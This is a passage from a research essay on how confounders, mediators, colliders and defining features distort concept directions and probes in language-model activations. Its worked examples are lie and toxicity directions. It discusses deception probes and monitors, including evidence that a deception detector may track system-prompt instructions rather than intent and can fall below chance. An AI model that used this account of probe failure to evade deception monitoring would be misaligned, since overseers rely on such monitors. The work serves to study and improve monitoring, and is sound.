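Sood proposes tests for a set of counterfactual pairs but does not apply them to data. The tests treat the few dimensions with the largest squared changes in activations as the concept's dimensions. The nuisance-leakage test measures how much length, sentiment, perplexity or topic changed in each pair, and correlates this with the pair's change along the concept's dimensions. A test for cross-concept interference checks whether one concept's dimensions nearly coincide with another's or predict the other's labels.

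A correlation across pairs can miss a gap that is the same in every pair. Take two axes from the numerical example, where deception adds 3 to the first and each word adds 0.1 to the second:

| Lie minus truth, in words | Difference of means | Sood's main dimension | Leakage test |
|---|---|---|---|
| +30 in every pair | (3, 3) | (1, 1) | No correlation |
| +60 in half the pairs, −60 in the rest | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | Strong correlation |

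In the first row, length contributes as much to the direction as deception does, but there is no variation for the test to measure. In the second row, the length changes cancel in the mean but account for most of the squared changes, and the test correctly rejects Sood's dimension. Anyone using a difference of means should therefore also report the average change in each covariate.

Sood's second concern is about controlling for the residual, the rest of the activation vector, when estimating the concept's effect on a reader. Suppose the concept is respectful tone in a company's replies to complaints, and respectful writers tend to add an apology. The apology is in the residual, so controlling for the residual removes the part of the effect that passes through the apology.

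Sood also warns that the control may open a collider path. Serious complaints may also prompt an apology, and they make customers less satisfied whatever the tone. Among replies with an apology, the respectful ones will then more often be responses to minor complaints, which makes respect look more effective than it is. Sood recommends estimating the effect with and without the residual. If the two estimates differ, only a causal diagram can show which one answers the question.

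### Concepts that must change for behavior to change

*Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model's behavior instead of a labeled concept. (This Goyal is not the author of the CaCE study.) In its example, a model reads a short biography and judges whether the person earns a six-figure salary. The model usually answers yes for lawyers and no for painters, but its answer for accountants depends on their gender. This gives four groups of texts on which the model behaves differently.

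A concept is a causal differentiating concept for two groups of texts if changing it alone can move some texts from one group to the other, and changing any other single concept never can. For example, changing only gender moves a text from the male accountants to the female accountants, and changing only occupation moves a man from the lawyers to the accountants.

The method learns a few coordinates from the model's activations that predict which group a text belongs to. It also requires that any two groups contain a pair of texts, one from each, that differ in only one coordinate. These pairs serve as approximate counterfactuals, so nobody has to write counterfactual texts. Goyal, Daumé and colleagues prove that the method recovers the true concepts, up to their order and scale, if the behavior depends log-linearly on the concepts and, for each concept, there are two groups that differ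 only in that concept.

They tested the method on real biographies with simulated answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the coordinates scored 0.86 for disentanglement, where 1 means that each coordinate captures at most one concept. Without the second requirement, the score was 0.05. The best pair of sparse-autoencoder features, chosen with knowledge of the true concepts, scored 0.76. The simulated answers met the method's assumptions by construction, so the test favored the method.

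When applied to real refusals by the same model, the method found two coordinates, which the researchers interpret as harmfulness and topic. They had no known answer to check these against. The harmful, harmless and merely harmful-looking prompts came from different collections, so the second coordinate might partly reflect which collection a prompt came from.

The method can discard a length gap that doesn't influence the model's behavior, even if the dataset isn't balanced for length. It will keep a property that the model uses, whether or not the concept causes that property in the texts. It can also miss a concept that the model represents but doesn't use for the behavior in question. The method therefore helps explain a behavior, but it doesn't replace a causal diagram for finding the direction of a particular concept.

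### What correlations and interventions show

A cosine between a concept direction and a covariate's direction measures their overlap, but it says nothing about how the overlap arose. It also depends on sampling error. Suppose that repeating the construction of one direction on new texts gives a cosine of r₁ with the first attempt, and that the same figure for another direction is r₂. If the errors are independent, then

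observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r₁r₂)

This correction can be large. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), directions from 150 pairs usually had a cosine above 0.95 with a reference direction from 500 pairs. But the 150 pairs were drawn from the same 500, which raises the cosine. A value of 0.95 corresponds to only about 0.86 between directions from two separate sets of 150. So a cosine of 0.86 between a balanced and an unbalanced direction from separate sets of that size would not be evidence that balancing changed anything.

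*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) made this kind of comparison for emotions in a speech model, using recordings from ten speakers. Directions for two emotions were more similar when they came from the same speakers than when they came from separate groups of five, and about a third of the apparent similarity came from shared speaker identity. Across separate groups, the two anger directions had a cosine of 0.65, while anger and surprise had a cosine of 0.60. If surprise is about as consistent as anger, the corrected cosine between them is 0.92, so the two directions are nearly the same. Steering reached its target for sadness, which was far from every other emotion, but not for emotions with such close neighbors.

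The cosine similarity between two steering vectors does not establish whether they affect behavior similarly. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 between vectors that had no effect on the behavior of Qwen-3.5 9B. For Gemma-3 12B, a vector computed from one dataset worked on another, even though it did not align with the vector computed from that second dataset.

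Explained variance, like a cosine, cannot show whether a probe detects the intended concept or something correlated with it. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* found that the choice of system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in the performance of deception probes, compared with 2.5% for the training data. The paper interprets this as evidence that the probes detect an intent to deceive. They could equally be detecting the instruction in the system prompt, and a detector of the same design fell below chance when von Klinski and colleagues used the same prompt for true and false answers.

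Interventions give stronger evidence, but what they show depends on what the researcher changes. Changing the dataset, as in the planted-topic experiment, shows that a covariate affected the direction. Adding the direction to a model's activations shows only how the direction changes the model's output. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, steered text with a vector for low image resolution, and the model wrote shorter and less certain text. That vector was computed from images, so a difference in text length cannot have affected it. Shorter output under steering therefore does not prove that the dataset's texts differed in length.

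A direction that detects a concept well does not necessarily control it well. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found this mismatch for deception, so a study of balancing should measure both detection and control.

### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to compare directions after balancing the same covariate as a confounder, as a mediator and as a collider. Such an experiment could use three datasets of generated answers in which lies are on average 30 words longer than honest answers:

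1. **Confounder.** Two sources request different lengths, and the one that requests long answers also requests more lies. Lying itself adds no words.
2. **Mediator.** A coin toss decides who lies, and a lie needs about 30 words of invented support.
3. **Mediator and collider.** A coin toss decides who lies, but difficult questions also need about 30 extra words, so length has two causes.

As a reference, the researcher would generate an honest and a deceptive answer to every question, with the source held fixed. Letting length vary gives the total effect, and requesting the same length for both answers gives the direct effect. The researcher would then compute directions from separate, unpaired answers with no balancing, with length balanced, and with the source or difficulty balanced. Matching discards texts, so every direction should use the same number of texts.

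Based on the numerical example, balancing length should bring the direction from the first dataset closer to both references. In the second dataset, it should change the estimate from the total effect to the direct effect. In the third, it should add a component toward "easy question", which the researcher can measure by comparing the result with a separate direction for difficulty. The researcher should also test each direction on new answers in which the honest ones are longer, and run a steering test that records both honesty and length.

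If balancing length gave nearly the same direction in all three datasets after correction for sampling error, the causal role of length would matter little in practice. The texts would be cheap to produce, since Scherbakov and colleagues generated two million stories for about $500.

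## Features that are part of a concept's meaning, and the limits of balancing

Suppose a researcher wants a direction for toxic comments and finds far more insults in the toxic set than in the non-toxic set. Containing an insult is part of what makes a comment toxic, not a result of its toxicity, so insults are a defining feature of the concept rather than a confounder, mediator or collider.

### Why a defining feature is not a mediator

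Researchers can, at least in principle, hold a mediator fixed through a separate intervention, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* requires when testing for a direct cause. For example, they can hold length fixed while varying honesty by asking for a sixteen-word lie and a sixteen-word honest answer. But if a comment is toxic only because of an insult, it is logically impossible to remove the insult and keep the comment toxic, so CaCE's assumption that one concept can change alone fails here.

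In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) make this argument about studies of discrimination. Their simplest example is an analyst who estimates the effect of being Catholic on some outcome and controls for belief in the resurrection of Christ. They agree that this is a mistake, but because "Catholic" and the belief have no clear meaning apart from each other, not because the belief is a mediator. A defining feature can't be an effect of the thing it defines, because causes come before their effects and these two exist at the same moment. Causal diagrams also require modularity, which means each causal link could change without altering the others. An arrow from "toxic" to "contains an insult" violates this requirement. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) reaches the same conclusion about diagrams that include both a social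 category and its defining attributes.

A defining feature can have exceptions without becoming a mediator. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out that many Catholics reject papal infallibility, and many toxic comments contain no insult.

A small calculation shows what balancing does in such a case. Suppose a comment counts as toxic if it contains an insult, a threat or both, and the model encodes the two on separate axes:

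h = (3 × insult, 3 × threat)

The dataset has 100 comments with only an insult, 100 with only a threat, and 200 with neither. The difference of means is (1.5, 1.5). If the researcher matches the two sets on insults, the 100 insulting comments have no non-toxic counterparts and drop out. The remaining toxic comments are all threats, and the direction becomes (0, 3). This is an accurate direction for threats, but not a direct effect of toxicity, because balancing has replaced toxicity with threats as the concept being measured. If she balances threats as well, no toxic comments remain.

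### Necessary and sufficient features

In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) draw a related distinction for text classifiers between words that affect the correct label and words that don't. A review that calls Spielberg's new film brilliant is still positive if another director's name replaces his. But removing "not" from "The differential will not grow" changes the label, because the sentence no longer contradicts a premise that says the differential compounds over time.

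They describe the difference with two probabilities. Let X be a feature of a text, Y its label, and Y(X = x) the label the text would have if someone set the feature to x. For a given context, meaning the rest of the text,

PN = P( Y(X ≠ x) ≠ y | X = x, Y = y, context )

PS = P( Y(X = x) = y | X ≠ x, Y ≠ y, context )

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that replacing a feature changes the label of a text that has both the feature and the label. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the feature produces the label in a text that has neither. Averaging over contexts gives each feature one PN and one PS. A director's name has a low PN and a low PS, so it is irrelevant. "Not" has a high PN for contradiction but a low PS, since most sentences with "not" don't contradict anything. *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*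 (2024) extends the two definitions from words to the individual elements of a classifier's last layer.

The word "idiot" behaves like "not". Replacing it in "You are an idiot" usually makes the sentence harmless, but "My brother called me an idiot" contains the word without insulting anyone present. PN also separates defining features from mediators such as length, because shortening a lie doesn't make it true. However, PN depends on how the data are labelled. If annotators tend to rate a dialect as toxic, the dialect will have a high PN for their labels even though it isn't part of what toxicity means.

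In the main experiment, Joshi and colleagues compared an irrelevant feature with a necessary one in MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The irrelevant feature was "!!", which they added to the ends of some sentences, and the necessary one was word overlap between the two sentences in a pair. They balanced the labels within each group of examples, trained a classifier on one group, and tested it on both.

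For punctuation, accuracy was about the same in both groups. For word overlap, classifiers trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailments, even though overlap did not predict the label in the training data. The proposed explanation is that classifying the two groups requires different knowledge. A high-overlap pair may depend on knowing that "whole week" means "entire week", while a low-overlap pair may depend on knowing that northern Canada is cold.

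This contrast is imperfect because the experimenters added "!!" artificially. The groups with and without it were otherwise similar, while natural high-overlap and low-overlap pairs differ in many ways. A natural irrelevant feature, such as a famous director's name, might also fail to transfer if reviews of famous directors differ in other respects.

In a second experiment, which is closer to concept directions, Joshi and colleagues used INLP, the projection method from the CEBaB comparison, to erase each feature from the classifier's representation. Erasing overlap greatly reduced accuracy on the hardest examples, but erasing the punctuation had little effect. They also measured how easily a linear classifier could recover each feature. Balancing the training data lowered the score for punctuation from 47.6 to 10.2 but left the score for overlap almost unchanged, going from 3.5 to 3.6. The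 model still had to use overlap, in combination with other features, to predict the label.

Necessary features are also harder to test. A researcher can test an irrelevant feature by changing it and checking that the output stays the same. Changing a necessary feature should change the output, so she has to vary the context instead, and the result depends on which contexts she chooses. On pairs with high overlap but no entailment, the same classifier scored 56.2% on one test set and 93.6% on another. A lie detector or toxicity monitor could also do well or badly depending on the contexts chosen.

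### How balancing can remove all of the signal

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing can do too little or too much. Their first example is a training set of four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word occurs once in each class, so no single word predicts the label. But a classifier can still memorize the pairs, and will classify "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". Preventing this requires balancing pairs of words too.

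The second example shows what that costs. The XOR function returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. To balance the pairs, someone has to add every input again with the opposite label:

| Input | Original label | Label of the added copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each input now has both labels, so the input no longer predicts the label. The same happens in any dataset once the balanced combinations are as long as its longest text. In a contrastive dataset, balancing the whole text in this way makes the contrast zero.

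For concept directions, however, the first step of this argument is a point in favor of balancing. With the four phrases, the direction for positive sentiment is

d = ½[h(very good) + h(not bad)] − ½[h(very bad) + h(not good)]

If a layer only adds up one vector per word, the word vectors cancel and d is zero. Anything left at a deeper layer comes from how the model combines the words, and "not bad" is positive because of how its words combine. Balancing single words therefore keeps the direction from merely encoding which words appear, without changing what each phrase means.

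Balancing still loses some useful information. The word "good" usually signals praise, and Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that models need such default meanings because writers leave so much unsaid. They accept that balancing removes some harmful correlations and can improve generalization, but they object to the goal of removing all of them. They leave open whether a useful middle ground exists. I think one does for contrastive datasets, but a researcher can find it only after deciding which features define the concept.

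### Informative features and invariant labels

Word counts are not enough to make that decision. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) examines a proposal by Gardner and colleagues that any correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. He distinguishes informativeness from invariance. A feature is informative if knowing it changes the probability of the label. The label is invariant to a feature if changing that feature in a text does not change the label.

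If restaurant reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi, and 80% of pizza reviews are positive, the word "pizza" is informative about sentiment, but replacing it with "sushi" does not change whether a particular review is praise. If half of all reviews, positive and negative alike, negate their adjective, "delicious" is equally common in both classes and uninformative by itself, yet replacing it with "greasy" reverses the sentiment. Whether a word is informative about sentiment and whether replacing it changes the sentiment are therefore separate questions. Eisenstein concludes that identifying a spurious correlation requires knowledge of the subject.

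In this model the text determines the label. Eisenstein notes that the label can also come first, as when a writer sets out to praise something, and that the question then becomes whether changing the label would change the feature. He leaves that version to later work, but asking both questions would separate the roles that matter here:

| Property | Does changing it change the label? | Does changing the concept change it? |
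|---|---|---|
| Forum slang, where the source is a confounder | No | No |
| Length of a lie, as a mediator | No | Yes |
| Insult in a toxic comment, as a defining feature | Yes | Yes |

Answering the first question requires an edit and a new label, while answering the second requires counterfactual pairs. Both methods depend on an editor who makes few off-target changes. Even if the answer to the second question is yes, there may also be confounding.

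*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates edits of the first kind. A language model proposes surface patterns, and a statistical filter keeps those that correlate with a label. Another model then rewrites texts to remove a pattern while preserving the label, and the researchers check whether a classifier's prediction shifts. On MNLI, removal shifted BERT's predictions for nine of ten patterns, but RoBERTa's for only six.

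The patterns include negation and word overlap, which Joshi and colleagues consider necessary. The two studies disagree because they replace words differently. Joshi and colleagues imagine replacing "not" with a random word that fits, which usually changes the meaning. A rewriter that must preserve the meaning can instead turn "did not leave" into "stayed", which removes the word "not" but keeps what it contributed to the meaning. Similarly, a writer can insult someone without using any particular insulting word, so balancing a list of swear words may be reasonable even though balancing insults is not.

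*UNMASK* is less convincing on how to recognize a defining feature. It treats a pattern as part of the label's definition, and therefore excludes it, if it occurs in too large a share of the texts with that label. By that rule, a forum signature found in 95% of toxic comments would count as part of toxicity, while an insult found in 10% would not.

### Narrowing the concept or reporting several directions

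If a concept has several defining features, a researcher can narrow the definition to one of them, or keep the broad definition and compute a direction for each feature. The choice matters because a single direction for the broad concept depends on how common each feature is in the texts. If 90% of the toxic comments in the earlier example are insults and 10% are threats, the direction is (2.7, 0.3). An insult then scores 8.1 and a threat only 0.9, so a monitor with its threshold halfway between the two sets' average scores, at about 3.7, would miss every threat.

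*Depicting deterministic variables within directed acyclic graphs* (Berrie, Arnold and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in epidemiology. When a category combines versions with different effects, its estimated effect is a poorly defined average that depends on how common each version is. The paper recommends drawing the whole and its parts in one diagram, then choosing explicitly which to study.

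In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines argue for reporting more than one result. In their hypothetical example, one kind of cholesterol prevents heart disease and the other causes it. Setting total cholesterol to "medium" gives a 10% or an 80% chance of heart disease, depending on which kind is high, so the most informative answer is the whole range. Even a randomized trial would give a single misleading number, and nothing would show that it depended on how the experimenters changed the total. In another version of the example, both ways of reaching "medium" give a 30% chance, so one number is enough.

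A similar check would work for activations. If separate directions for insults and threats nearly coincide, one toxicity direction is enough. If they differ, I would report both for any monitor meant to catch toxicity in general. This requires more detailed labels and a rule for combining the scores, and flagging a comment when either score is high will raise more false alarms. A narrower direction is better when the application needs only one part of the concept, such as steering a model away from insulting users. The researcher should then call it an insult direction, because calling it a toxicity direction would mislead whoever uses it.

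The separate directions for insults and threats should each be computed by comparison with comments that have neither feature. Comparing insulting comments with other toxic comments gives (3, −3), because a toxic comment without an insult must contain a threat. Berrie and colleagues describe this effect in nutrition, where eating more carbohydrate means eating less of something else if total energy intake is held fixed.

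### The case for strict minimal pairs

Some researchers would rather change as few words as possible than argue about definitions. The best precedent is a résumé experiment discussed in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025). Experimenters randomly assigned Black-sounding or white-sounding names to résumés, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. Readers can conclude that the names made a difference without having a theory of race.

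The argument is even stronger for language models, because a model with fixed weights receives only the text, whereas an employer may know things that are not on the résumé. If two sentences differ in one word, that word accounts for the entire difference in activations. Topic, source and most of the style cannot contribute, and neither can other shared properties that nobody thought to measure. Anyone can also read the pairs and see what changed, which is hard with two sets of long texts matched on a dozen covariates.

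The pairs don't establish whether the changed word stands for the concept. Mossé and colleagues treat a concept as a summary of more detailed properties and ask researchers to state which details count toward it. Their example is a bird trained to peck at anything red. Painting a crimson object cyan has the same effect on the bird as painting a scarlet one turquoise, so "red" is a usable cause even though nobody can change it without changing the exact shade. On the same grounds, they reply to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann that a concept can be a cause as long as the diagram doesn't list it beside its own parts and different ways of changing it have about the same effect.

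Minimal pairs can test that condition if they use several kinds of edit. For example, a researcher could add an insult in one group of pairs, a threat in another and an expression of contempt in a third, then compare the three directions. If every pair swaps the same word, the result could be little more than a direction for that word. Balancing individual words across the two sides also helps. "You are a fool" and "You are no genius" are insulting, while "You are a genius" and "You are no fool" are not, but each word occurs equally often on both sides.

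Editing one word can change the meaning of the words left unedited. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's critique applies to a résumé that lists Howard University, a historically Black institution, because an employer may read that line differently beside a different name. Likewise, "thanks a lot" sounds grateful after "Mate," and sarcastic after "Idiot,". A model's activations on "thanks a lot" can differ too. That difference is part of the insult's effect, which is another reason not to average activations over the edited word alone.

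Strict pairs also exclude most mediators. A lie that differs from the truth by one word has no invented details to support it, so the resulting direction approximates the direct effect of lying.
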